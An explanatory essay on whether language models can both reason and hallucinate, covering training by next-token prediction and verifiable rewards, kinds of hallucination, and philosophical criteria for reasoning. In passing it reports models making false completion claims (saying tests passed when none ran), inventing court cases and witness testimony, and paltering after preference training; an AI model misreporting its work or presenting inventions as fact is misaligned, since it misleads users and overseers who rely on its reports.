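# Can a language model both reason and hallucinate, and what counts as evidence of reasoning?

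## What do reasoning and hallucination mean when they are said of a language model?

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that have been further trained to answer questions and carry out tasks. People who discuss how far to trust these systems often use the word "reasoning" for what a model seems to do when it works through a hard problem and gets it right, and "hallucination" for when it states something it has made up, fluently and with no sign of doubt.

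The same model can both reason and hallucinate. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Opus 5, the six problems from that month's International Mathematical Olympiad, the top competition for pre-university students. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model wrote complete proofs for all six and scored 42 out of 42. Anthropic also quizzed it on 41 topics, which it had to answer from memory, without web search. Its accuracy was 11% higher than its predecessor's, but its hallucination rate was also 6% higher.

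In law, an answer of that kind often cites a court case that never happened. In October 2026 the English High Court considered a prosecutor's written record that referred three times to a 2024 case called *R v J*. No such case exists (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*). The prosecutor said she had meant a different, real case, and the judges did not explain how the citation arose. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the Guardian's understanding that it came from an AI response to an internet search.

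A language model can write a flawless Olympiad proof and then, when asked for a legal precedent, cite a case that no court ever decided. Some people infer from the invented case that the model does not reason. They argue that someone who was really thinking about the law would notice that they could not recall the case, whereas the model writes the same confident sentence whether or not the case exists. On this view, the model only produces text that looks right, and its proofs are presumably more of the same. Other people infer from the proofs that the model does reason. A proof with a gap loses marks however good it sounds, so they conclude that a system that gets full marks must be reasoning and that the invented cases are a different kind of defect.

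Researchers disagree about whether language models reason. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University suggests that the models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text, which is closer to pattern matching than to reasoning. In the same article, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says that "the model is reasoning like a human would". The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also arises because people use the words "reasoning" and "hallucination" loosely and because there is some confusion about what training does.

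### How a language model learns

In the first stage, pretraining, the network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The training program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.69 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the penalty slightly smaller, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Grammar, facts, the layout of a legal brief and some arithmetic all help with prediction, so the network learns some of each.

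That penalty does not measure whether the text is true. OpenAI stresses in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) that the training text has no true-or-false labels, only examples of fluent language. Citations in legal briefs have a recognisable form: two names, a volume, a page, a court and a year. *Don’t hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025) gives a real citation, *Jones v. Parmley*, 465 F.3d 46 (2d Cir. 2006), alongside an invented one, *Carson v. Haddonfield*, 115 F.3d 64 (8th Cir. 2005). The invented citation is much closer to what lawyers write in briefs than an admission of not knowing the precedent would be.

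After pretraining, developers train the network further to make it an assistant. Some of this training relies on human judgment. Anthropic, for example, uses crowd workers to choose between responses and to probe the model for unsafe behaviour.

Reinforcement learning is another part of this later training. The model makes an attempt, which is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Under a *verifiable reward*, the score comes from an automatic check. Suppose a competition problem has the answer 204. The model writes sixteen attempts, a program checks the last line of each, and four end in 204. Training then makes the text of those four attempts more likely and the text of the other twelve less likely. For code, the check is whether it runs and passes its tests.

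Mathematics and programming suit this method because a machine can check whether an answer is correct, and Kambhampati thinks this explains much of the models' steady improvement in both. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no such check. In the example above, the program checks only the last line, so an attempt that happened to reach 204 through a wrong step gets the same reward as a sound one.

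### Chains of thought and reasoning models

In 2022 researchers found that language models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt included examples with the working written out, or just told the model to think step by step. The text a model writes between the question and its final answer is called its *chain of thought*. One reason it can help is that every token the model writes becomes part of the input from which it predicts the next. For example, a model multiplying 17 by 24 can first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so that it only has to add those two numbers to get 408.

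A *reasoning model* is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers, without being asked. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first. The chains have since grown very long. Anthropic allowed Claude Opus 5 up to 256,000 tokens of output for each Olympiad problem, enough to fill more than one novel.

The terms "chain of thought" and "reasoning model" suggest more than anyone has established. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", his term for calling part of a program UNDERSTAND and then half-believing that it understands. Quanta Magazine applies the same complaint to the vocabulary of AI reasoning, with some justification. It is safest to treat "chain of thought" as the name of a kind of text and "reasoning model" as the name of a model trained in a certain way. These names leave open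 whether the text records the process that produced the answer and whether the model reasons.

### The kinds of hallucination

OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of how often models make unsupported claims over several turns of conversation, counts an output as a hallucination if neither the model's stored knowledge nor the documents in its context support it. The two definitions mostly agree, but they differ on lucky guesses. If a model does not know someone's birthday but happens to name the right day, its answer is a hallucination only under the second definition, because it is true but unsupported. Here, "hallucination" means a plausible statement that is false or unsupported and that a model presents as if it were known. This covers at least four rather different things.

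Some hallucinations are invented facts about the world. Examples include *R v J* and the ten fabricated cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York lawsuit in which a lawyer had used ChatGPT. *Mata* is listed in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions about such material. The database held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to the legal-data company Vaquill (2026). It covers only material that reached a judge, so it can't be used to calculate any model's error rate, and most of the entries for American lawyers do not identify the tool.

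A model can also invent only part of a claim. *HalluHard* gives the example of a model that cites a real paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but describes the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Fan and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated if either the reference or the content fails, and content fails far more often. On research questions without web search, GPT-5.2-thinking, an OpenAI model since superseded, had a reference failure rate of 28.1% and a content failure rate of 73.8%. On legal questions, also without web search, the overall rate was 33.5% for that model and 44.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. Because these overall rates count both kinds of failure, they do not show that a third or more of the cited cases did not exist.

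Hallucination can mean making statements that a supplied document does not support. In September 2026 the Supreme Court of New Mexico fined a defence lawyer $5,000 over a brief in a murder appeal. He had given ChatGPT the trial transcript and other case materials to summarise, and the brief contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. A gap in the training data is a poor explanation, since the model had the case materials. Anthropic tracks a similar failure as "input hallucination", which includes misreporting a file, the output of a tool or something the user said earlier. Fan and colleagues doubt that such errors cleanly measure the tendency to hallucinate, because keeping to a given text depends partly on following instructions.

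Surveys such as *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) call this second kind "faithfulness hallucination". The name is confusing because researchers also use "faithfulness" for how well a chain of thought reflects what actually produced the answer. From here on, "faithfulness" refers only to this property of chains of thought.

Definitions of hallucination conflict over false steps in an argument. Fan and colleagues exclude such errors, so in their view a model that writes 1 + 1 = 3 has reasoned badly but not hallucinated. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of models that act through software tools, lists "reasoning hallucinations" as one of five types of hallucination. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) goes further and applies the term "procedural hallucination" to answers in which every statement is true but which the model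 reached by flawed reasoning or without proper evidence.

Deciding whether bad reasoning steps count as hallucinations can settle the argument about reasoning before anyone has looked at a model. If every bad step counts, some hallucinations are reasoning failures by definition, and finding that a model which hallucinates in this way reasons badly tells us nothing new. If no bad step counts, a hallucination rate carries no direct information about reasoning. It seems best to count a false step as a hallucination only when the model presents it as established, for instance by invoking a theorem that does not exist or calling a false inequality obvious, and to keep such steps separate from invented facts. A true conclusion reached by bad steps is bad reasoning but not a hallucination. False steps may also be harder to spot than invented facts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning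 with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the orderly, logical look of a reasoning model's answers makes the errors in them more credible.

Some hallucinations are false reports of the model's own actions. A model working as a programmer may say that it ran the tests and they all passed, when it ran none. Anthropic calls these "false completion claims". To catch one, you have to check the log of what the model has just done; an encyclopedia or case file would not help. In Anthropic's automated audit, Claude Opus 5 made false completion claims about as often as earlier models, or less often, even though it invented more facts than its predecessor on the closed-book quiz. The rates of different kinds of hallucination evidently need not rise and fall together, and a single "hallucination rate" can hide the differences.

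Courts, developers and nearly all of the technical literature use the word "hallucination" for all of this, and changing the name would make the evidence harder to follow. Some writers prefer "confabulation", which is arguably the better comparison. In medicine, a hallucination is a perception without an object, such as a voice in an empty room, and a language model that invents a court case has not misperceived anything. Neurologists use "confabulation" when some patients with damaged memory fill a gap with a made-up account and have no intention to deceive. The term is still useful in a narrower sense, for the made-up accounts that people give of their own reasons and memories and the false accounts that models give of their own processes.

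### A working description of reasoning, and three ways to mark it

Quanta Magazine describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion by linking steps that follow logically from one another. As a starting point, reasoning can be defined slightly more loosely as reaching a conclusion through steps that support it. This definition requires neither consciousness nor perfect reliability, and it allows for good reasoning from a false premise. Researchers dispute stricter definitions.

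Even this loose description separates an argument from its sources. When the High Court turned to the fictitious case *R v J*, it considered it important whether the legal principles attached to the case were wrong. The claimant's barrister accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her criticisms of the others, so the principles stood even though the case cited for them did not exist. This shows why invented sources and bad arguments need separate checks, though it does not show that any AI system reasoned its way to the principles.

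Mathematics has the most developed ways of checking an argument. *Final-answer grading* marks only the result. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 this way with RiemannBench, a private set of 25 research-level problems, each with a single answer that a program can verify. In *proof grading*, a marker reads the whole written argument and takes off points for errors and gaps. The Olympiad uses proof grading and marks each problem out of seven points.

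*Lean* is a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* notes that some AI entrants in the 2025 Olympiad submitted their answers in Lean. Google DeepMind's 2024 systems needed experts to translate the problems into languages such as Lean first, as IT-Online (2025) reported, while its 2025 model worked in ordinary language throughout. Readers of a Lean proof don't have to trust its author about the steps, but someone must still check that the formal statement of the theorem matches the original question.

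## What must a system do for its performance to count as reasoning?

"Reaching a conclusion through steps that support it" describes reasoning fairly well, but it gives little help in deciding whether a particular machine reasons. A machine's name is not evidence that it does. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) complained about wishful mnemonics and proposed a remedy. He wrote that a researcher who has named a program's main loop UNDERSTAND should rename it G0034, then try to convince himself or anyone else that G0034 implements some part of understanding. According to the online note *wishful mnemonics* (2023), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, later listed the lure of such names among the common fallacies about AI.

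The remedy works for reasoning too. Suppose a company sold its newest reasoning model as G0034 and called the chain of thought "intermediate output". Its makers would then have to say what G0034 does that deserves the word "reasoning", and they could point to at least five things:

- **Outcome:** it solves new problems that people can solve only by reasoning.
- **Process:** it reaches its answers by steps that support them.
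- **Generality:** its success survives changes in the surface, size and domain of the problems.
- **Reliability:** it gets things right dependably and corrects its own mistakes.
- **Understanding:** it takes its premises to support its conclusion, and draws the conclusion for that reason.

Someone can accept one of these criteria and reject another, and much of the disagreement over language models seems to come from people doing this without saying so. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind similarly complain that there is no clear framework for measuring progress towards "artificial general intelligence", and that this ambiguity fuels subjective claims.

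### Outcome

The case for judging reasoning by outcomes starts from how people judge each other. An examiner tests whether a student can reason by setting an unfamiliar problem and reading the answer, without examining the student's brain. On this view, anyone who holds machines to a stricter standard should explain why. An essay discussed in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* makes the same argument about general intelligence, saying that we attribute it to individual people "on the basis of much weaker evidence" than we have for current language models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave a more practical reason when he told Quanta Magazine that discussing what the models can do is more productive than discounting it because of how they do it.

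In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block stated the strongest version of the outcome view before attacking it. He began with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist, mostly by looking for keywords such as "father" and returning a stock question about them, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore dropped the judge and required only that the replies be sensible. He also required a capacity to reply sensibly rather than a tendency, since an intelligent being might be paralysed or feigning stupidity. On this definition, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.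 By "intelligent" Block meant roughly "possessing thought or reason", so the argument also applies to reasoning.

Block then described a machine that meets the definition. Two parties could type only finitely many conversations in an hour. A huge team of programmers lists the ones in which the second party always replies sensibly, perhaps by imagining what a particular person would say, and stores them on tape. When a user types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the user types C, it finds the conversations that begin A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of those. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", although it can keep this up for an hour on any subject and may even make clever puns that its programmers thought of.

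Block offered a second case to show that he was not just changing the meaning of the word. Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. He does this by copying each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board, a method he found in a comic book. Once we know this, the games are no longer evidence of his intelligence.

Block argues that the lookup machine refutes the outcome view even if nobody could build it, because the view is a claim about what intelligence is, and a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. He accepts that the tape would be impossibly long. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation takes a hundred of them, the tape must cover about (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe.

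That seems right as philosophy, but it limits what the example can show about language models. No physical device could hold the tape, so a model that gives sensible answers over an open range of questions must be doing something else. It might be closer to a hybrid that Block mentions briefly, which combines a smaller stock of stored conversations with Weizenbaum's tricks. Block thought this hybrid might do as well in the test as most people would. Subbarao Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" looks like a far more sophisticated version of it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes his diagnosis. It argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, which would leave room for a better behavioural test.

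Whether a problem counts as "new" under the outcome criterion depends on what the system has already stored. Nothing anyone types is new to the lookup machine, for example. Even a careful outcome test therefore needs some information about the system beyond its output.

### Process

Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism. Applied to reasoning, it suggests that a system must reach its answer by steps that support the answer. Mitchell defends a similar view on practical grounds. She told Quanta Magazine that people want "the right answer for the right reason" so that they can trust the systems, including when nobody can easily check the result. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes an image classifier that was right partly for the wrong reason. It successfully picked out malignant skin cancers in photographs,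 but one of its important cues was a ruler, which was less likely to appear in photographs of harmless growths. The classifier would presumably not succeed in a clinic that put a ruler in every picture.

Block argues that this criterion isn't a prejudice in favour of human brains, which is a common worry about it. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychology works very differently from ours. Denying that they are intelligent would be "crude human chauvinism", he says, and psychologism does not require it. Psychologism rules out certain ways of producing behaviour, such as looking up every reply, but it allows intelligent behaviour to have different kinds of origin. Block admits that he can't say much about the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires. His argument therefore settles the case of the tape but leaves open nearly every case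 between the tape and a human being, including language models.

The process criterion applies to the steps that produced the answer. Written steps are part of the output, and Block's machine could print a proof in which every line followed from the lines before if a programmer had put that proof on the tape. Experiments on faithfulness have to test whether a chain of thought matches the steps that produced the answer.

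A system may not be reasoning even when it reaches its answer through steps that support it. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's formal definition of a proof as a sequence of statements *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ in which each *A*ᵢ either is an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, *A*ⱼ and *A*ⱼ ⇒ *A*ᵢ. A program could start from the axioms, apply this one rule in every possible way and print the results. Given unlimited time, it would print a proof of every provable statement, reaching each one through steps that support it. Most people would still hesitate to say that it had reasoned to any particular theorem, because nothing in the program directs it towards one theorem rather than another. When a mathematician finds a proof, much of the reasoning seems to lie in choosing which step to try.

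In practice, evidence about how a language model reaches its answers is mostly indirect. Nesterov points out that anyone can now train a neural network to beat a human at chess, but no one can look at the network's matrices and explain the chess insight it uses. A language model is even harder to interpret this way.

### Generality

A student who has memorised a textbook problem and its solution can write the solution out perfectly, but is lost if the teacher alters the problem slightly. Mitchell uses this example in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), and it is probably the best short argument for the generality criterion. A student who grasped the principle could solve a whole family of such problems. In an interview about five years earlier, Mitchell had described a program that played an Atari game very well but had to relearn it from scratch if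 someone moved the paddle by a few pixels.

*Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate awareness in artificial systems, uses a related distinction from José Hernández-Orallo between specialised systems, which are best evaluated on their tasks, and more general ones, which should be evaluated on abilities such as reasoning or inductive learning. A language model is a general system, so its score on any one set of problems is a poor basis for judging it.

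But failure after some changes to a problem is stronger evidence against reasoning than failure after others. Replacing the names in a logic puzzle doesn't change the logic, so a system that then fails was probably relying on the names. Failure on a larger problem may instead reflect limited memory. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, notes that English speakers who easily follow a short sentence about a barking dog may lose the thread when clauses about a cat and its owner pile up in the middle. They still know English grammar, but they have run out of working memory. A change of domain also tests knowledge, since someone who reasons well about chess may know no chemistry. For language models, it is also hard to say what would count as a new domain. Mitchell says that she doesn't know how to talk about transfer when a system has been "trained on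 everything", especially in a field like mathematics.

In principle, Block's machine could meet this criterion too without reasoning, because its tape covers the reworded questions as well as the originals. In practice the machine is impossible to build, because variations of a problem multiply much faster than anyone can store answers to them. For the same reason, perturbation tests can be good at exposing memorisation.

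### Reliability and self-correction

Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should carry out an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. One correct answer may be luck. *Just aware enough* uses reliability to distinguish a genuine ability from an isolated success. It also requires non-coincidence, to keep evaluators from mistaking memorisation or gaming of the test for the ability.

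The philosopher Hilary Kornblith defends self-correction as a criterion for reasoning. *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian, 2018) reports his comparison of a frog and a piping plover. A frog sucks up a piece of birdshot rolled in front of it as if it were a fly, and does the same with the pieces that follow. A nesting piping plover feigns a broken wing to lure predators away, but stops doing so for a particular animal once experience has shown that the animal is harmless. Kornblith holds that the plover is reasoning because it combines what it perceives with what it has stored, on the basis of their content.

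Reliability is not enough for reasoning. A pocket calculator is far more reliable at arithmetic than any accountant, but few people think it reasons. Reasoning doesn't require near-perfect reliability either, since a person who draws a bad inference has still drawn an inference. Reliability therefore seems to measure how well something reasons rather than whether it reasons at all. The exception is an error that persists despite any amount of contrary evidence, as the frog's does.

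The source of the correction also matters. Kambhampati and Mitchell both note that a reasoning model often runs inside ordinary software, called a harness, that guides it and checks its outputs. If a harness discards ninety-nine wrong attempts and keeps the hundredth, the combined system may be dependable even though the model is not. Mitchell recalls an early program by Douglas Lenat that combined mathematical ideas by the hundred. Most of the results were junk, and a human had to go through them to find the interesting ones.

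### Understanding and the taking condition

The most demanding criterion comes from philosophers who study inference. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, begins with a person who wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, and concludes that the streets are wet because they know that if it rained, the streets are wet. The inference is quick and takes little effort, yet Boghossian regards it as something the person does. According to his *taking condition*, to infer is to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion because of that.

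Boghossian argues that we cannot distinguish inference from association unless reasoning requires something like treating the premises as a reason to believe the conclusion. He describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", then thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The second thought depends on the content of the first, so Kornblith's account would count the transition as reasoning. But the man does not treat his fun as a reason to believe in the suffering. Sceptics about language models describe a similar process when they say that text resembling premises merely triggers text resembling a conclusion.

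The main objection descends from Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". *Reasoning without regress* (2019) states the problem compactly: if the claim that the premises support the conclusion must itself be one of the premises, an infinite regress follows. In the rain example, the thinker begins with two premises:

1. Rain fell overnight.
2. If rain fell overnight, the streets are wet.

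Suppose that before concluding anything the thinker must also accept:

3. If 1 and 2 are true, the streets are wet.

The thinker now has three premises and needs a fourth, that those three support the conclusion. Adding the fourth creates the need for a fifth, and so on, so the thinker never concludes that the streets are wet.

Boghossian thinks the regress can be stopped because, at least in basic cases, the thinker has a vivid intellectual impression that the premises support the conclusion, rather than inferring that they do. He thinks acting on that impression requires no further inference either. Similarly, a tennis player may intend to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right, and this general intention guides the stroke without any reasoning during the rally. Crispin Wright (2012) instead concludes that the taking condition should be dropped.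 *Inference Without the Taking Condition* also holds that a person can infer a conclusion without representing the premises as supporting it.

Whoever is right, the regress applies to language models too. When a model writes "this follows from lines 1 and 2", it adds a third line to the argument. That line may be true and help readers, but it can't by itself make the step from premises to conclusion an inference, just as Achilles couldn't make the Tortoise infer by adding to the list. At some point the system has to go from the premises to the conclusion, and the open question is what makes it do so.

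Boghossian excludes machines because he is interested in a notion of inference on which a thinker is responsible for reasoning well or badly, and "we don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning". He says that he is stipulating this notion, and he allows that transitions sensitive to content may account for what people call inference in animals and machines. Much of his account is therefore compatible with a model's argument depending on its premises. He also holds that people making quick inferences tacitly take their premises to support their conclusions, since they are usually unaware of doing so. If tacit taking is enough, it is hard to see how to rule it out in a machine just by noting that nothing in the machine looks like it.

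The same tacitness makes the criterion hard to test. The best available evidence is probably that a system treats premises as reasons. Such a system can tell which premises a conclusion needs, gives up the conclusion when one of them fails and nothing else supports it, and rejects a bad argument even when its conclusion is true. These tests may still give mixed results. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine about a philosopher who divides understanding into 25 types, and about language models that write a coherent short story and then fail in odd ways on questions about it. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues are more positive overall, saying that large language models appear to have some understanding of language.

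### Competence, performance and fair tests

All five criteria concern what a system is able to do, but a test shows only what it did on one occasion. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, the underlying knowledge or capacity, from *performance*, its use in a particular case. A native speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Similarly, Firestone explains that babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They apparently expect things to fall, and drop their toys just because they have poor control of their hands.

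Firestone wants comparisons between humans and machines to allow for such constraints. Some image classifiers confidently gave the label "crossword puzzle" to patterns that looked meaningless to people, but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made human volunteers choose from the same sort of list, the volunteers agreed with the machines more often than chance. For language models, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions the constraints of prompt format and context length, and notes that human participants may get instructions and practice trials while models get neither. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of another unfairness, "anthropofabulation", which is scoring a machine against an inflated picture of what humans can do.

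The distinction between competence and performance can be used to excuse any failure as "only performance". Researchers can test that excuse by identifying the constraint that might be hiding the competence, removing it, and seeing whether the failure persists. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees lacked only the vocal tract for speech raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it safer to conclude that he lacked the competence. Firestone draws a similar conclusion about nine image-recognition networks that stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same or different. Poor acuity did not explain the result, and humans and machines chose between the same two answers.

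A system's successes need the same scrutiny as its failures. In her 2026 paper "Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models", Mitchell argues for adopting the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals. She asks researchers to watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in fluent machines, run control experiments, vary the test items, investigate how a system gets its results, distinguish performance from competence, and study failures rather than set them aside.

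Mitchell's favourite warning is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered sums by tapping a hoof. The horse was reading people's faces, and the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that it failed when it could not see the questioner or when the questioner did not know the answer. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine about an AI system that did well on questions about scientific diagrams and kept doing the task when researchers withheld the diagrams. She thinks such controls are rare because most AI researchers trained in computer science, and she says her own education in the field did not require a course in experimental method.

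The table gives the kind of observation that bears on each criterion, assuming that the test is fair in Firestone's sense.

| Criterion | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The system solves problems whose solutions it could not have stored or received from elsewhere | It fails on new problems of the same kind, or someone finds the source it copied |
| Process | Changing a step inside the system changes the answer as the argument says it should | The answer stays the same without the information it should depend on, as with the missing diagrams |
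| Generality | Success survives new wording, numbers and subjects, and declines with size only as memory or time runs out | Success collapses when only names or irrelevant details change |
| Reliability | The system succeeds repeatedly and finds its own errors without outside hints | It repeats an error despite clear evidence, or the harness does all the correcting |
| Understanding | The system identifies the premises a conclusion needs, and withdraws the conclusion when its only support fails | It accepts good and bad arguments alike as long as the conclusion sounds right |

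## Does making things up show that a model cannot reason?

Critics who move from invented court cases to the absence of reasoning seldom write out every step. Written out, the argument looks something like this:

1. Language models sometimes state made-up things as fluently and confidently as true ones.
2. A system that was reasoning would not do that.
3. So a model is not reasoning when it makes things up.
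4. The process that produces a model's inventions also produces its correct answers.
5. So a model is not reasoning when it answers correctly either.

Nobody disputes premise 1. Step 3 follows from 1 and 2, and step 5 follows from 3 and 4 if we accept the process criterion, that the process behind an answer determines whether a system reasoned its way to it. The argument can therefore be disputed only at premises 2 and 4. The common-mechanism version relies mainly on premise 4. The indifference version supports premise 2 on the grounds that a reasoner would care whether its statements were true, and the reliability version does so on the grounds that a reasoner would notice when they were not.

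### One process for true and false statements

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defends premise 4 in *Humans versus Machines*. He writes that a language model produces true and false statements in the same way, by "statistically reconstructing what words are likely". He adds that perfect training data would not remove the errors, because the process that lets a model generalise also creates its hallucinations.

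OpenAI agrees that models trained on error-free data would still make errors, but its analysis weakens the rest of the argument. The analysis covers reasoning models and models that search for documents, and it "does not rely on properties of next-word prediction". If it is right, systems that work quite differently from next-word predictors would hallucinate too, so a hallucination is poor evidence that a system merely predicts words.

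The phrase "the same process" is also ambiguous. Premise 4 is trivially true if it means only that the same network produces every token by the same procedure. But everything a person says comes from nerve cells firing, and we don't conclude from this that a person's guesses and proofs are the same kind of thing. Premise 4 supports step 5 only if what happens inside the network when it writes a line of a proof resembles what happens when it invents a case. Marcus may be right that it does, but the fact that models make things up can't establish it.

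Even a shared process in this stricter sense would not settle whether a model can reason. A student who copies one figure wrongly and then adds up the column gets the wrong total, but she has still added. A process that yields both flawless proofs and fictitious cases could be one that never reasons and is sometimes right by chance, or one that reasons but sometimes starts from false premises. Marcus also supports the first reading by saying that models "literally don't know the difference between truth and falsehood" and can't check their own work, but those claims belong to the indifference and reliability versions of the argument.

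### Indifference to truth

In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished the liar, who must keep track of the truth to hide it, from the bullshitter, who doesn't care what is true. Wyatt, in *Output first*, traces the current debate about language models to *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a 2024 paper by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater. They call speech "soft bullshit" if the speaker is indifferent to its truth, and "hard bullshit" if the speaker also means to mislead the audience about his aims. They think ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because either it has no intentions, and so doesn't intend to tell the truth, or its intentions come from a design that aims at convincing text. On this account, its true statements are soft bullshit too.

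*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training makes models indifferent to truth. When developers train a model on human preferences, they reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, which leaves "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient". On this account, making a statement truer would not in itself raise its score, so training does not push the model towards truth.

Calling language models indifferent to truth overstates the case, because training can favor true answers. Human raters can mark down falsehoods they spot, and a verifiable reward depends on whether the final answer is right, however crude the check. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports part of the complaint. It introduces a "Bullshit Index" to measure a model's indifference to truth, and it associates training on human feedback with more indifference and more paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. But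 if one stage of training can raise the indifference, another can presumably lower it, which would make it a matter of degree rather than an inherent trait of language models.

Wyatt also reports a reply by Gunkel and Coghlan (2025), who point out that models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, at least partly. They also object that the comparison with human bullshitters treats a model as something that could have cared about the truth, and that the account doesn't distinguish good output from bad. Wyatt illustrates this last objection with two outputs that would both count as "bullshit" on this account, despite a difference that matters to the person asking. In the first, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on deflationary theories of truth, none of which exists. In the second, Claude is asked to assess a draft paper as a hard-headed referee for the journal *Mind*, and finds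 significant flaws in the arguments that the writer had missed.

Wyatt proposes judging the output rather than the process behind it. He calls an assertion offered to an inquiry bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. He concedes that a more sophisticated account of the process might survive Gunkel and Coghlan's objections. His definition is sensible for readers of chatbot answers, but it no longer supports the argument from hallucination, because an output that is worthless in this sense may still have come from reasoning.

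Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, argue against describing those mistakes as "bullshitting", "hallucinating" or "confabulating". They argue that a metaphor fails if the two things it compares are too dissimilar, if it is unclear how their parts correspond, or if the thing meant to explain the other is itself unclear, as in "life is hell". In their view, none of the three words helps anyone understand the mistakes, which should be expected from a pattern-detecting system "designed to work most of the time".

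The indifference version has a more basic weakness, because people often reason without caring whether their conclusions are true. A barrister can build an excellent case for a client without having any opinion on whether he is innocent. A student can work out what follows from premises that the teacher made up. Frankfurt's bullshitter may reason shrewdly about what will impress his audience. A model's indifference to truth would be a good reason not to trust its claims without checking them, but it would show that the model doesn't reason only if reasoning had to aim at true belief. That requirement is close to the understanding criterion, which philosophers dispute even for people.

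### False premises and bad inferences

Logicians call an argument *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. A valid argument with a false premise can therefore have a false conclusion. Legal arguments are rarely valid in this strict sense, but they too can be well reasoned and still have false premises.

In *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, made up a passage like one a model might write in a legal brief. It begins with a real balancing test from *Graham*, under which the government has little interest in arresting people for petty offences. It then cites an invented case, *Carson v. Haddonfield*, as finding that officers used excessive force when they pepper-sprayed jaywalkers who offered no resistance. Suppose a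 model applied this to a client whom the police had pepper-sprayed for dropping litter. It might argue that littering is about as petty as jaywalking and that the client did not resist either, so the force was probably excessive. This would be a good legal argument if *Carson* were a real case, so the model has made an error of knowledge, but its inference from the false premise is fine.

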